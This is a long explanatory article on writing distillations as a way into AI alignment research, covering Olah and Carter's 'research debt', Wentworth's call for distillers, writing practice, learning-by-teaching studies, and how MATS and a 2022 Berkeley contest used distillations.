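# Writing distillations as a way into AI alignment research

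## What is a distillation, and why were newcomers to alignment asked to write them?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, a distillation is a clearer explanation of existing research. The writer takes someone else's paper, proof or long post and makes it easier to follow by adding the motivation for the result, worked examples and an intuitive account of why the argument works. Machine-learning engineers also use the word for an unrelated technique, training one model (usually a small one) to reproduce the outputs of another.

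Since about 2021, people who want to enter the field have been advised to write distillations, both to learn the material and to show a potential mentor that they have learned it. This advice draws on two short texts, an essay from 2017 and a forum post from 2022, but both describe distilling as difficult, specialised work, and neither was aimed mainly at beginners.

### Research debt

Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher, wrote the essay *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), which Shan Carter illustrated. It starts from the idea of technical debt, programmers' term for the extra maintenance they face later when they write code quickly now. Olah and Carter argued that researchers build up a similar debt whenever they publish an idea and move on before anyone has explained it properly. The essay appeared in Distill, an online journal that Olah and others had founded. According to Topos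 Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), they founded it because machine learning was producing new methods very quickly and had no authoritative sources to explain them.

LessWrong, a public discussion site where much alignment research first appears, has a page called *Distillation & Pedagogy* that reprints the essay's list of the forms this debt takes. Some ideas have no good explanation anywhere. Others are still rough because nobody has found the right analogies or language for them. Bad notation is another form, and it lasts because a field tends to keep the first notation it invents. Physicists, for example, still call an object with extra electrons "negative". The last form is noise, which means there are so many papers that readers struggle to extract one plain sentence from each. Olah and Carter thought that experts feel the debt mainly in this way.

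Their argument for spending effort on explanation rests on simple arithmetic. In a group of N researchers who all try to follow one another's work, each person spends *a* hours explaining their own work and *b* hours understanding that of each of their N − 1 colleagues. Each person's total is therefore *a* + *b*(N − 1), and only the time spent understanding others grows with the group. Suppose an explanation takes 10 hours to write and 2 hours to understand. In a group of 50, each member then spends 108 hours. If everyone instead writes for 20 hours and this halves the reading time, the total drops to 69. In a group of five, the same change would raise the total from 18 hours to 24. If a field grows and its members don't explain their work any better, eventually nobody can keep up, and they retreat into narrow specialities.

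Olah and Carter wrote that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, and they expressly ruled out handing distillation to "less skilled non-experts". They thought researchers neglect it because most good ones do better for themselves by pursuing the next result, not out of vanity or a wish to look clever. In their experience, plenty of other people would like to distill but have no career path, nowhere to learn, few role models, and colleagues who do not count the work as a real contribution.

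### Wentworth's call

By early 2022, alignment researchers had a visible example of the problem in infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Its developers advertised in March 2022 for someone to help communicate it. *Distillation & Pedagogy* lists that advertisement and four separate attempts by other people to explain the theory, dating from January 2021 to September 2023. Also in March 2022, Lizka (2022), in *Distillation and research debt*, recommended Olah and Carter's essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers overlap with LessWrong's, and explained the essay's two central terms.

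Three weeks later, on 4 April, John Wentworth, who works on the mathematics of abstraction, published his appeal, *Call For Distillers* (Wentworth, 2022). He wrote that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their ideas intelligible, and that even the competent ones lose time over it. He gave his own work as an example. He had worked out roughly why two definitions of an abstraction agree, one treating it as information that a system carries redundantly, the other as information that stays relevant at a distance. His post on the result came out about two months later, because explaining the mathematics decently took that long. Even then he did not think much of the explanation, and he still had no post that conveyed why the result was interesting.

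He proposed two jobs.

| | Independent distiller | Adjunct distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Works from | Research that other people have published | Direct, regular contact with one researcher or a small team |
| Adds | Motivation and intended applications; new examples; the key intuitive story, and its place in those applications | Similar explanations and examples; time saved for the researchers; a view for outsiders of what the team is thinking and why; examples good enough to speed up the research itself |
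| Main limit | Skill at inventing examples and at finding the intuitive story behind the mathematics | Finding someone to work with |
| Wentworth's example | Rob Miles | Mark Xu |

Only an adjunct distiller could have done much to shorten Wentworth's two-month delay. An independent distiller starts after the research is public, which helps readers but doesn't shorten the author's delay, unless authors come to feel free to publish rougher drafts.

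Wentworth's examples show that nobody fitted the roles closely at the time. Miles makes YouTube videos about technical results and arguments. Wentworth noted that Miles aims at a somewhat more popular audience than the post had in view, though people in the field had found the videos useful. Xu had worked with two established alignment researchers, Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, and had written up some of their thinking. Wentworth believed that Xu did this to do technical research himself later. He called that "a pretty good strategy" and expected it to become a common pathway, but added that people who meant to specialise in distillation long term would become better at it.

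The aside about Xu is the only part of the post about distilling as a route into research. The rest is a demanding job description. A distiller must be able to come up with intuitive examples unaided while reading or talking through a mathematical argument, and to extract its core story. The distiller also needs to write or draw well enough to convey technical intuitions to a wider audience, and should do most of the work of connecting the researcher and the reader, so that neither has to spend much effort. An adjunct must also write quickly and often, without perfectionism.

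The advice on getting started was much less daunting, which probably explains much of what followed. Wentworth wrote that people could become independent distillers by choosing some research and distilling it. Outsiders can easily inspect the work, so a beginner should soon have pieces to show in a grant application, although the first ones might not be very good. He advised would-be adjuncts to just ask researchers, which he thought worked surprisingly well, and to make clear what they would add. Those who wanted to prove themselves first could distill some of the researcher's public work, or interview the researcher about one part of it and write that up as a trial of working together.

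### How a call for specialists reached beginners

Anyone could follow those instructions right away, and a growing number of people wanted to join the field. A LessWrong moderator who featured the post hoped to establish distilling as a way for them to start contributing. Another commenter, already a researcher, urged anyone who had become less confused about something to write the explanation that would have helped them earlier. The commenter called this an excellent project for people trying to enter the field, and had spent their own first few months in it doing the same.

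One newcomer, who had spent three years majoring in chemistry, commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Wentworth's *Call For Distillers*. They wanted to "upskill in AI quickly" and saw distilling as a way to learn while being useful, but did not know which research was worth distilling or what a great distillation looked like. Another commenter suggested recruiting technical writers from the software industry, who already explain complicated products for a living, and this was much closer to what Wentworth had asked for.

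Organisers also treated the call as one for beginners. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, had already tried distillations in 2021, and by late April 2022 students could enter a distillation contest. A later reviewer of *Call For Distillers* observed that the title has the word "Distillers", not "Distillations", and that contests and training programmes do not automatically produce distillers. The distinction is fair, because a few dozen first attempts by different people are worth much less to the literature than the fiftieth attempt by one person who has become good at it. First attempts may still be worth making to teach the writers, even if nobody else reads them. Wentworth's post was chiefly about improving the literature, but most of the people who answered it did so to learn or to teach.

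### A disputed word

Readers also disagreed about the name. One commenter under Wentworth's post preferred "pedagogy", because chemical distillation removes the excess to leave something concentrated, and a good teacher often does the opposite. A dense proof with almost no English in it is the concentrated version, while the explanation people want has diagrams and stories and covers the same point from several angles. Another commenter could often state the core of an idea in a few sentences, but found that this left readers with too big a leap, and thought the work called for "dilution & blending". Others found "pedagogy" too broad, since it also covers things like how long a lecture should run before a break, and one of them suggested "explainer". Someone else defended "distillation", picturing a physics paper full of formulae from which the distiller removes the jargon and leaves the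 main ideas. On LessWrong, the person who asked *What are your favorite examples of distillation* had a sense that distillation, as Olah and Carter meant it, stresses clarity more than pedagogy does and is more willing to be opinionated.

The disagreement mattered in practice, because writers who think of distilling as concentration will cut material, while those who think of it as teaching will add it. The first sense was already in use on LessWrong. *Gathering thoughts on Distillation*, written by a member of the site's team in 2019, proposed a system for condensing overlong posts and meandering comment threads, in which the original authors could mark whether a distillation represented their views well. One commenter suspected that distillations had been helpful so far because people wrote them only when the subject was important and they would do it well, and predicted that this would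 hold less often as the practice spread. The call for specialists soon shifted toward the first sense too. Four months after Wentworth's post, Hazell (2022), in *Another call for EA distillers*, credited it as his inspiration and asked for someone to summarise important ideas in a digestible form for readers who could not keep up.

A more basic objection was that distilling is not a separate activity. Researchers doing original work also read something, get confused and resolve the confusion, but they seldom write down how. Someone trying to explain a result may also find a mistake in it, which is original research. The commenter who argued this wanted grant-makers to reward good explanation and active researchers to consider pausing to write some, even if it slowed their own work. A second commenter suspected that the idea of a special job called distilling comes from treating alignment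 as mathematics, where the unit of progress is a theorem that may be badly written up but is hard to dispute. The conceptual parts of the field advance through argument and counter-argument across many posts, so restating a position well already contributes to the debate. Hallgren (2023) made a related argument in *The benefits of distillation in research*, that restating a problem can allow researchers to apply mathematics developed for something else, and that distillation helps them find such restatements faster.

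One commenter answered the objection by saying that many people who hope to become alignment researchers would not be good enough to do very effective research, and that some of them might achieve more as distillers or teachers. This is the weakest point in the case for making distillation a separate profession. If Olah and Carter are right that good distillation takes as much understanding as discovery, people who fall short as researchers will often fall short as distillers too. The reply holds only if someone can be poor at finding new results and still excellent at inventing examples. That is plausible, since the reverse is common enough. Wentworth's complaint was that capable researchers explain badly.

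One commenter, a mathematician, doubted that researchers should leave the explaining to others. The commenter worked in two areas of geometry, one where authors are expected to explain thoroughly and another where incomplete explanations are standard. People in the second area sometimes move faster as a result, but they leave gaps in the foundations that cause trouble later and miss critical points in details that nobody wrote down. The commenter conceded that the complaint was strictly about rigour rather than clarity, though the two tend to go together. The objection applies most to the adjunct role, which Wentworth recommended partly because it would spare researchers the writing.

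### Longer or shorter than the source

By 2023, Wentworth himself was unhappy with much of what people were calling distillation. Sharat Jacob Jacob, a newcomer testing his fit for communication work, had taken part in Wentworth's stream of the SERI MATS workshops and had asked him how long a distillation should be. *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?* (Jacob, 2023) reports his answer. Wentworth still thought distillations were valuable, but he said a growing number merely repeated the original or cut it down to its main insights. He believed a good percentage of distillations should be longer than their sources. This fits the 2022 post, in which nearly everything an independent distiller contributes is an addition to the source.

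Jacob responded by dividing distillations into expansive and contractive ones. An expansive distillation enlarges on the source so that each paragraph is easier to digest and readers can come back to it for reference. A contractive one summarises the key points. He saw a use for both, because a writer who summarises many papers quickly will also discover which of them are confusing enough to need the longer treatment. He also distinguished explanatory distillations, which break down difficult passages without offering new intuitions, from intuitive ones, which use analogies and short stories. Of the four combinations, he doubted the value of only the contractive explanatory kind, which might as well refer the reader to the key insights in the original. By Wentworth's standard, contractive distillations are mostly closer to abstracts than to distillations, and a newcomer who writes one has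 skipped the part that requires understanding.

The line between distillation and original research is also hard to draw. Jacob had practised on the opening post of a series based on a well-known paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper analysed what happens when a trained model is itself an optimiser, and introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for this. A commenter replied to Jacob that the paper was itself a distillation, and among the most valuable in alignment, because it set out a cluster of mental models that many people in the field were already using. On that view, a distillation can introduce new terms and become the standard reference for its subject. Jacob was surprised. He had found the series dense when he first read it, and it became easier only months later.

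## How is a distillation written, and what does its writer learn?

Wentworth listed what a distillation should add to its source, but neither he nor Olah and Carter explained how to write one. Most of the practical advice comes from people who wrote distillations and reported on the work, and from readers who had struggled with undistilled papers.

### From the source to a first draft

The source should be important and hard to read. Someone looking for material on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for posts that were full of jargon, less well known than they deserved, and worth more people understanding. Another writer, who had distilled one of Wentworth's mathematical posts, concluded that other researchers' ideas were more worth distilling because Wentworth already writes well and often by the field's standards. This writer suggested Paul Christiano's blog posts, which are famously opaque,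 and ideas that researchers are too busy to write down. Distilling unwritten ideas requires talking to the researchers, so most beginners will do better with an opaque post.

The next task is to find the step where readers get lost. One commenter under *Call For Distillers* complained that proof writers state that X has property Z and expect the reader to remember that X has property Y and that Y implies Z, often when neither fact appears in the piece. After decoding such a proof, the commenter found about 90% of it obvious, but nothing had marked the 10% that made it work. A distiller who gives every line equal attention will repeat the fault. The distiller's own confusion is the best guide to the hard part, and is worth writing down early because people soon forget what used to confuse them.

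The writer should then put the source away and try to rebuild the argument from memory. Any step they can't reproduce is one they would otherwise have copied. Some experiments support this approach. *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction* (Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments in which students explained material to an absent or imaginary audience. In one, university students who both taught a lesson on the Doppler effect and practised recalling it scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test than students who only taught it. Students who only practised recall did as well as those who did both. Much of what a distiller learns may therefore come from rebuilding the argument, before they have written anything for a reader.

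### A small example: dividing the gold

A new example can also test the source. *Alignment research exercises*, a list of a few dozen problems that AI researcher Richard Ngo published in early 2022, is a good place to try this. Ngo rated the problems from one to three stars for difficulty and assumed roughly the background a reader would have after the technical track of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory reading course. Some of the problems are standard knowledge in machine learning and others are open research questions. One two-star exercise is to write a distillation by finding an important alignment concept that lacks a good explanation and explaining it more accessibly.

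A one-star exercise comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they earn together. A split of the group's earnings is in the *core* if no subgroup could do better by leaving and working on its own. In Ngo's example, N miners have found large gold bars, and carrying each bar takes two miners. A subgroup S therefore earns floor(|S|/2), half the number of its members, rounded down. Ngo wrote that the core contains only the split that gives each miner ½ if N is even, and is empty if N is odd.

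Suppose there are three miners, who receive x₁, x₂ and x₃. Together they can carry one bar, so the shares must add up to 1. Any two of them could leave and carry a bar by themselves, so a stable split must also satisfy

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1.

Each miner appears in two of these conditions, so adding all three gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3. The miners would need at least 1.5 bars in total, but they have only 1. No split works, so the core is empty. If two miners agree to take half a bar each, the third can offer one of them 0.6 of a bar to change partners and keep the other 0.4. Whoever is left out can then do the same.

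Four miners can carry two bars. Miners 1 and 2 need at least 1 between them, and so do miners 3 and 4. Since the total is 2, each pair must get exactly 1. The same reasoning applies to every possible pair. Miner 1's share plus miner 2's is therefore 1, and so is miner 1's plus miner 3's, so miners 2 and 3 receive the same amount. Repeating the comparison shows that all four shares equal ½. This split is stable because any subgroup already receives half a bar per member, which is at least what it could earn alone.

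The claim fails with two miners. Together they carry one bar, and either alone would earn nothing, so any split of the bar that gives each miner zero or more is in the core, even one that gives it all to one miner. The argument for four miners doesn't apply because it compared one miner's total with two different partners, and here there is only one partner. Ngo's statement about even N therefore omits a necessary condition, that N is greater than 2, which a reference article on the core includes when it gives the same example. The statement about odd N also has an exception, when N is 1. A lone miner earns nothing, so the core is not empty because it contains the split that gives that miner zero.

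These omissions won't matter to most readers of the exercise, but someone who only summarised it would have copied the error. Working through the smallest cases also shows that the third miner forces equal shares. In another of the exercise's games, 1,000 people own a left shoe each, 1,001 own a right shoe each, and a pair sells for $10. The group can drop any single owner of a right shoe without losing a sale, so none of those owners can hold out for a payment, and in the core the owner of the left shoe gets the whole $10 from each pair. A distiller who used only the miners' game might leave readers thinking that the core favours equality.

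Ngo had not tried to solve all the exercises on his list, and he warned that the star ratings might be well off. One exercise is to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI system learns what a person wants by working with them, does not solve the alignment problem. A reader followed the link to the answer and couldn't see how its assumptions about agents and utility functions related to the danger. A shorter answer in the comments is that the method depends on how well the person can demonstrate or communicate what they want, which probably won't be enough to train a system with superhuman abilities. This one-sentence distillation addresses the point where the reader got stuck.

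### When a summary turns into research

A distiller also has to tell readers what the result is for, and should tell them where it may fail. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) did both for Wentworth's research programme, and ended up contributing research of their own. Wentworth's hypothesis is that many different minds, human or artificial, will learn the same high-level summaries of the world and ignore the same low-level detail. For example, a person watching a gear may track how fast it turns but not how each atom in it moves. Wentworth had developed the idea over many posts, mostly with informal mathematics, so a careless reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a theorem.

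Jenner and colleagues separated two claims that people had sometimes treated as one. The first is that many systems learn similar abstractions. The second is that a particular piece of mathematics, about information a system carries redundantly, describes those abstractions well. They divided these into nine smaller claims and set out four ways the theory might help with alignment, such as showing researchers what to look for inside a neural network. They also wrote full proofs of two theorems that Wentworth had only sketched. The sketches had been public for about a year and a half, and nobody else had fully formalised them.

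The close reading revealed several gaps. The theorems cover how much information an abstraction contains, but not how a mind stores it. An extreme example is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but is no help to anyone who needs the input. Likewise, two minds could hold the same information even if neither could translate the other's version.

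The definitions also depend on the choice of variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions carry redundant information, but the redundancy disappears if they are described by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Some of the theorems hold only at infinite distance, whereas a gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Finally, Wentworth had described the claim that the relevant summaries are low-dimensional as "basically proven", although his theorems did not address their dimension.

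Wentworth replied in the comments. He agreed entirely about storage and infinite distance, and was already working on both. He admitted he had been overexcited when he wrote "basically proven". He rejected the objection about variables because he thought the local structure of physical cause and effect gives a strongly preferred way of dividing the world into parts. One author doubted that this would rule out descriptions such as the centre of mass, which physicists use all the time. Wentworth also defended his informality, saying formal proofs are worth adding only once you know the right formal setting. He later conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected.

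This is the best example in the field of a distillation that improved on its source, but few newcomers could have written it. Its three authors, one of whom was then in the SERI MATS programme, knew enough mathematics to complete the proofs and talked with Wentworth several times to check their understanding. In a later review, one of them was unsure that the post had been especially useful, mainly because people were by then discussing natural abstractions much less. The reviewer still thought that very high-effort distillations and critiques could be a good use of time, but would have concentrated on a few key points instead of trying to cover everything.

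### Checking the draft, and what it costs

Writers are poor judges of their own clarity. A commenter under Wentworth's post recommended a method from software design, in which the writer sits beside someone from the intended audience, or joins them on a video call, and has them think aloud as they read. The writer watches where the reader slows down or misunderstands. The commenter suspected this would be an easy improvement few people were making.

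The original author can catch a different kind of fault, the mistakes a distiller makes while filling in missing steps. In an experiment in *Learning from Instructional Explanations*, one group of learners received shortened explanations with prompts to infer the rest, and another group received complete explanations. The first group gained more conceptual knowledge and drew more useful inferences, but also made more harmful errors. Corrective explanations helped them only when they came with a prompt to revise what they had written. So a distiller will probably learn more from an author's comments by rewriting the faulty passage than by just noting the correction.

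A writer who can't get an author's attention can ask other readers for feedback. Joyee, a Berkeley undergraduate who hoped to become an alignment researcher, posted her first distillation, of the paper "Scaling Laws for Transfer", on LessWrong and asked for critiques. Strangers can show a writer where the text is confusing, but they are less likely to notice that it misrepresents the paper.

The person who distilled Wentworth's mathematical post estimated that understanding the mathematics took two to three hours and the whole piece about three days. Wentworth also spent roughly two hours on drafts and conversations. The writer was still dissatisfied, because the original point now seemed fairly obvious and the explanation much too long. If those were eight-hour days, understanding the source took only about a tenth of the writer's time. Finishing a public distillation is therefore a slow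 way to learn what is in a post, unless the writer also learns a good deal more from the writing itself.

### Does explaining teach the explainer?

Distilling resembles two activities that education researchers have studied, teaching and self-explanation. In self-explanation, learners stop to explain to themselves what they have just read or done. *Analyzing Self-Explanations in Mathematics* points out that people explaining something to themselves can rely on what they already know, whereas an explanation for someone else has to start from what that person knows. Distillers explain the argument to themselves while rebuilding it and to others while writing it up.

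*Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* describes an influential early experiment on self-explanation by Chi and colleagues. They tested 24 eighth-grade students on the human circulatory system, then had 14 of them read a 101-sentence passage about it and explain each sentence before going on. Bisra and colleagues (2018) later combined 69 results from studies that prompted learners to explain material to themselves. The average effect, as reported in Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), was 0.55 standard deviations, which would put the average student who received prompts ahead of about 71% of those who did not. Experiments were needed to tell whether explaining makes learners effective because, as the British Psychological Society noted in its account of the study, effective learners tend to explain things to themselves anyway.

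In *Interactivity*, Kobayashi (2019) compared face-to-face teaching with indirect teaching, in which students make a video or write an explanation for someone who is not there. The control groups studied the same material without expecting to teach it.

| What the learner did | Average effect (standard deviations) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Explained to themselves while studying a text | 0.79 | Clearing House Unterricht |
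| Explained to themselves while solving problems | 0.48 | Clearing House Unterricht |
| Explained to themselves while studying worked examples | 0.36 | Clearing House Unterricht |
| Taught indirectly, without expecting to while studying | 0.23 | Kobayashi |
| Taught indirectly, after studying in order to teach | 0.48 | Kobayashi |
| Taught face to face, after studying in order to teach | 0.84 | Kobayashi |

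A distiller studies in order to teach and then teaches indirectly, so 0.48 is the closest match. Kobayashi (2024) found the same figure for learners who had expected to teach in a newer meta-analysis of 39 studies. The effect is respectable, but these students had a much easier task than learning from research papers. In one experiment on preparing to teach, described in Tech & Learning's *When Students Prepare to Teach, They Learn Better*, 206 undergraduates read a simple text of just over 500 words. The experimenters could also be sure that the text was correct, while a distiller may spend days on a source that turns out to be wrong. Lasting benefits are less certain too. In *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017) found small to moderate gains on immediate tests but were more cautious about ordinary classrooms. None of these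 studies measured whether people who explained things later did better research.

People may also learn less from explaining something in writing than from explaining it aloud. In one experiment covered by Lachner and colleagues, students who explained logical reasoning on camera remembered more than students who reread the text, but students who explained it in writing did not. In another, on combustion engines, students who explained aloud scored 0.67 standard deviations higher than those who wrote on questions that required them to apply what they had learned. The reviewers tentatively suggest that writers have less sense of an audience, since they used "I" and "you" less often. If so, a distiller might benefit from talking the argument through with someone before writing it up.

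Other findings are more encouraging because they concern conditions that a careful distiller meets. Students learned more by teaching a difficult text than by simply recalling it, though they learned no more by teaching an easy one. Students who explained the material between two periods of study learned more than those who explained it only at the end, apparently because they noticed what they had not understood while they could still go back to it. Feedback on written explanations improved students' ability to apply the material. But students who knew very little beforehand often gained nothing, probably because they had too little to explain, so a complete beginner should do some background reading first. Teaching also mostly failed to improve practical skills such as finding faults in electrical circuits, so a newcomer should not expect to learn how to run experiments on AI models by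 distilling papers about them.

Lachner and colleagues describe only one direct comparison between summarising a text and teaching it, and summarising did worse. Primary-school pupils took a text home for the weekend and either wrote a summary, made a video teaching it to someone else, or studied it again. Those who made the video scored 0.71 standard deviations higher on the test than those who restudied, though the novelty of making a video may explain part of this. Those who wrote summaries did no better than those who restudied. Children working on a short school text are very different from alignment researchers, but the result gives newcomers some reason to take seriously Wentworth's complaint about distillations that only shorten the original.

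## What happened when programmes used distillations to select and train people?

The students' involvement in those experiments ended with a test. Between 2021 and 2025, several alignment programmes asked newcomers for distillations with more at stake, either to decide whom to admit or to train people they had already taken on. Organisers were fairly open about what they spent and what resulted, but they did not compare the writers with similar people who had spent the time on something else.

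### The SERI MATS trial and what replaced it

In late 2021, several months before Wentworth published his call, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative ran the trial that grew into MATS. It wanted to help people who had finished a reading course such as AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) start working on research problems. The organisers asked AGISF's discussion leaders to suggest promising participants, interviewed those suggested, and paid the people they chose for 10 hours a week over six weeks. Evan Hubinger, the only mentor, supplied a reading list and picked some pieces of research, mostly posts from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment work. Each participant signed up for one piece and wrote "a distillation and expansion" of it.

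The organisers expected 10 to 15 posts and planned to publish them over ten days in December. Hubinger would assess each one and decide whether its author could go on to spend two months researching a problem from his own list. The organisers also asked readers to vote and comment, and invited any researcher who liked a post to consider mentoring its author.

This was a reasonable test for the work MATS then wanted people to do. By "alignment theory" the organisers meant reasoning about the problem from first principles, without running experiments. Explaining a conceptual post well takes many of the same skills, and Hubinger knew the sources well enough to spot a misreading. It is harder to tell whether his verdicts were right. Participants had already been recommended and passed an interview, so the distillations only had to separate people within a strong group. Anyone he turned down did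 not get to do the research, so the trial could not show whether they would have done it well.

The trial was also an expensive way to choose people, because each participant was paid for 60 hours of work before the decision. MATS had 461 applicants in summer 2023, and giving all of them the same trial would have meant paying for 27,660 hours of work and finding someone to read the results. The programme changed its methods almost immediately.

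| Round | How MATS chose people | What participants produced |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, late 2021 | Recommendation and interview, then a distillation | The distillation |
| Summer 2022 | Questions set by each mentor, then a two-week research sprint | Research with a mentor |
| Summer 2023 | Mentors' questions and tasks | A research plan and a ten-minute talk |
| Winter 2023–24 | Mentors' questions and tasks, with coding tests for some | A research plan and a talk |
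| Winter 2027 (applications in 2026) | Short essays, a reasoning test, assessments that vary by track, and mentors' own interviews and work tests | Usually a research plan and a talk |

The organisers explained the first change in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022). Mentors' time was the scarcest resource, and the organisers would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, so they let each mentor write questions to identify people that mentor would be happy to supervise. Distillation did not disappear from the programme immediately. In July 2022, three days after the research sprint was due to end, a participant posted a distillation of Hubinger's work on "training stories", written for the programme.

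By 2023 the main written assignment was a plan for new research. Participants had to name the risk that motivated their research, explain how the research would reduce it, and plan a specific project. A member of staff and seven former participants graded the plans, partly to help decide who would receive further funding. MATS was also testing applicants for different skills. In winter 2023–24, 40% of the people it accepted had a perfect score on a general programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. According to *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025), mentors would judge candidates mainly on their answers to mentors' questions and on relevant research experience.

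For the round that opened in 2026, MATS asked applicants for two answers of about 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants to the empirical track could then face assessments of research taste and a coding test of three to five hours. None of the standard stages requires a distillation, though MATS says some streams may ask for a writing sample. MATS also forbids applicants to use language models except where a test's rules permit it. This ban would be hard to enforce for an explainer written at home over several weeks.

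A newcomer's distillation can still help indirectly. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants and lists blog posts, publications and open-source projects as things that can show research ability. It advises people to publish posts to build a track record and earn good references. In 2021 a distillation was the deciding piece of work, but now it is weighed against papers and working code.

### The 2022 distillation contest

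The student effective altruism group at UC Berkeley held a contest inspired by Wentworth's call and open to students at any university. According to *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022), entrants had to choose a piece of alignment research, say which parts they would distill, and explain them more clearly with a new example or application. They could also propose their own solution to the problem the research addressed. The suggested sources included several of Wentworth's posts, Hubinger's series on learned optimisation, and optional readings from AGISF.

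Besides better explanations, the organiser wanted to reach computer science students who had never heard of alignment, and to let people test their fit for the work and earn some recognition. The contest received 48 entries from 26 universities and awarded 17 prizes of $250 to $2,500, worth $9,000 in total.

Five people who worked in alignment judged the entries, and two of them read each one. They scored depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. They also gave an overall rating without using the rubric, and could add any number of points for an "X-factor" that the other criteria didn't cover. The announcement had also listed rigour, but the organiser's later description of the rubric did not.

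Some judges mark more harshly than others, so the organiser divided each score by that judge's average. A 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. This works if the judges received batches of similar quality, which is plausible when each read about 19 entries. The organiser then took the 19 entries that both judges had scored above average, ranked them by each of their two adjusted scores, added the two ranks, and gave prizes to the entries with the lowest totals. More than a third of all entries received money, so a prize alone was much weaker evidence about a student than admission to MATS would have been.

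Before the contest closed, one commenter worried that an entry might read well but contain misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. The winning entry gives some idea of how serious this risk was. In *Understanding Selection Theorems*, Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, explained Wentworth's programme for proving what kinds of agents will do well in a given environment. His example compares two floor-cleaning robots. Robot A prefers a polished floor until it has applied the polish, then prefers the floor without it, so it applies and removes polish forever. Robot B has consistent preferences and moves on to the next room. A builder who keeps the better prototypes will therefore end up with robots more like B.

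Khoja's entry, which the judges gave first prize, traced A's trouble to a goal that takes the current state of the room as an input. A commenter objected that B's goal probably depends on the state of the room too. B gives each state a number and acts to increase that number, while A may go straight from a state to an action or a preferred next state. Another commenter defended Khoja's wording because he was describing only one component of each robot. The technical point was debatable but did little damage to the explanation. The first commenter said the examples conveyed the right intuition and thought this was probably the best-written entry they had seen.

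Second prize went to Gabriel Wu, then at Harvard, for *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*. He explained a 2017 paper on tiny changes to an image that make a neural network misclassify it. Let *f*(*I*) be the label that the network gives to image *I*, and let Δ be a small change to the image. Wu contrasted two situations:

- for every *I* there is some Δ such that *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*);
- there is a single Δ such that, for every *I*, *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*).

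The two differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is", but the second is much worse because an attacker can prepare one change and reuse it on any picture. The 2017 paper found changes that came close to this, fooling networks on a large fraction of pictures. Wu added a safer case, in which no small change works, and a hopeless one, in which every small change does. Wentworth had asked for this kind of addition, and Wu wrote that coming up with the four categories helped him understand how such changes relate to the boundaries between a network's classes.

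The organiser spent roughly 60 to 80 hours on the contest and other people spent about 70, which together comes to around three hours per entry. The students probably spent much more time than that. If each of them worked for three eight-hour days, which is how long the distillation of Wentworth's mathematical post took, they spent more than 1,100 hours in total, and most went unpaid.

The contest had some success as a way to recruit people. Five of the entries came from Berkeley, most of them from students new to the group. A couple of the newcomers soon joined its reading groups or social events. People also asked the organiser for the winners' details in order to invite them to events.

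The evidence that the contest identified talent is weaker. The organiser asked Wentworth for feedback and reported that the winner seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS. Wentworth was well placed to judge whether someone had understood his ideas, but this was an informal opinion about one student who had chosen to explain his work. It isn't evidence of how well the judges ranked the other 47 entries.

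Some of the prizewinners have since done well in the field. Adam Khoja does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety, according to his AI Frontiers contributor page. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him as a co-author of a 2024 paper on whether safety benchmarks measure safety, and of the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. Wu is now a MATS mentor and an alignment researcher at OpenAI, and previously directed Harvard's AI safety student group. He also published a 2024 paper on estimating the probability of rare outputs from language models, based on his work at the Alignment Research Center.

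The results list one of the $500 winners as "Callum McDougal, Cambridge", who is almost certainly Callum McDougall. McDougall writes in his Effective Altruism Forum profile that he founded ARENA, a technical training programme for AI safety, spent about six months on Anthropic's interpretability team, and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

These careers can't show that the contest had any effect. All three winners were studying at leading universities and were interested enough in alignment to write an entry in their own time, so they might well have entered the field anyway. They are also the easiest winners to trace, because people who left the field are less likely to have a public profile that mentions it. Testing even the weaker claim that judges can identify future researchers from their distillations would require knowing what happened to the 31 entrants who won no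 money. Comparing those who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed would be more informative, but the result would be very uncertain with so few entries.

### Course projects and a practicum

Some AGISF participants chose to write a distillation as their final project. In September 2022, Jonas Hallgren and McDougall launched a follow-on course for people who had finished AGISF or had equivalent knowledge. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes a six-week trial run for three to five groups, each with three or four participants and a facilitator. Wentworth had seen an earlier version and told the organisers to rebuild it from scratch.

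Participants would spend the first week on what makes a distillation valuable and the second on how successful researchers write. From this they would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation useful and which techniques would help. The third week would cover literature reviews and breaking down difficult concepts. Participants would write in weeks four and five, with a minimal version due after week four. In week six they would review how well their ideas had worked. The organisers compared this to the scientific method. However, each participant could test a hypothesis on only one distillation, and the course ended before they could apply what they had learned to a second.

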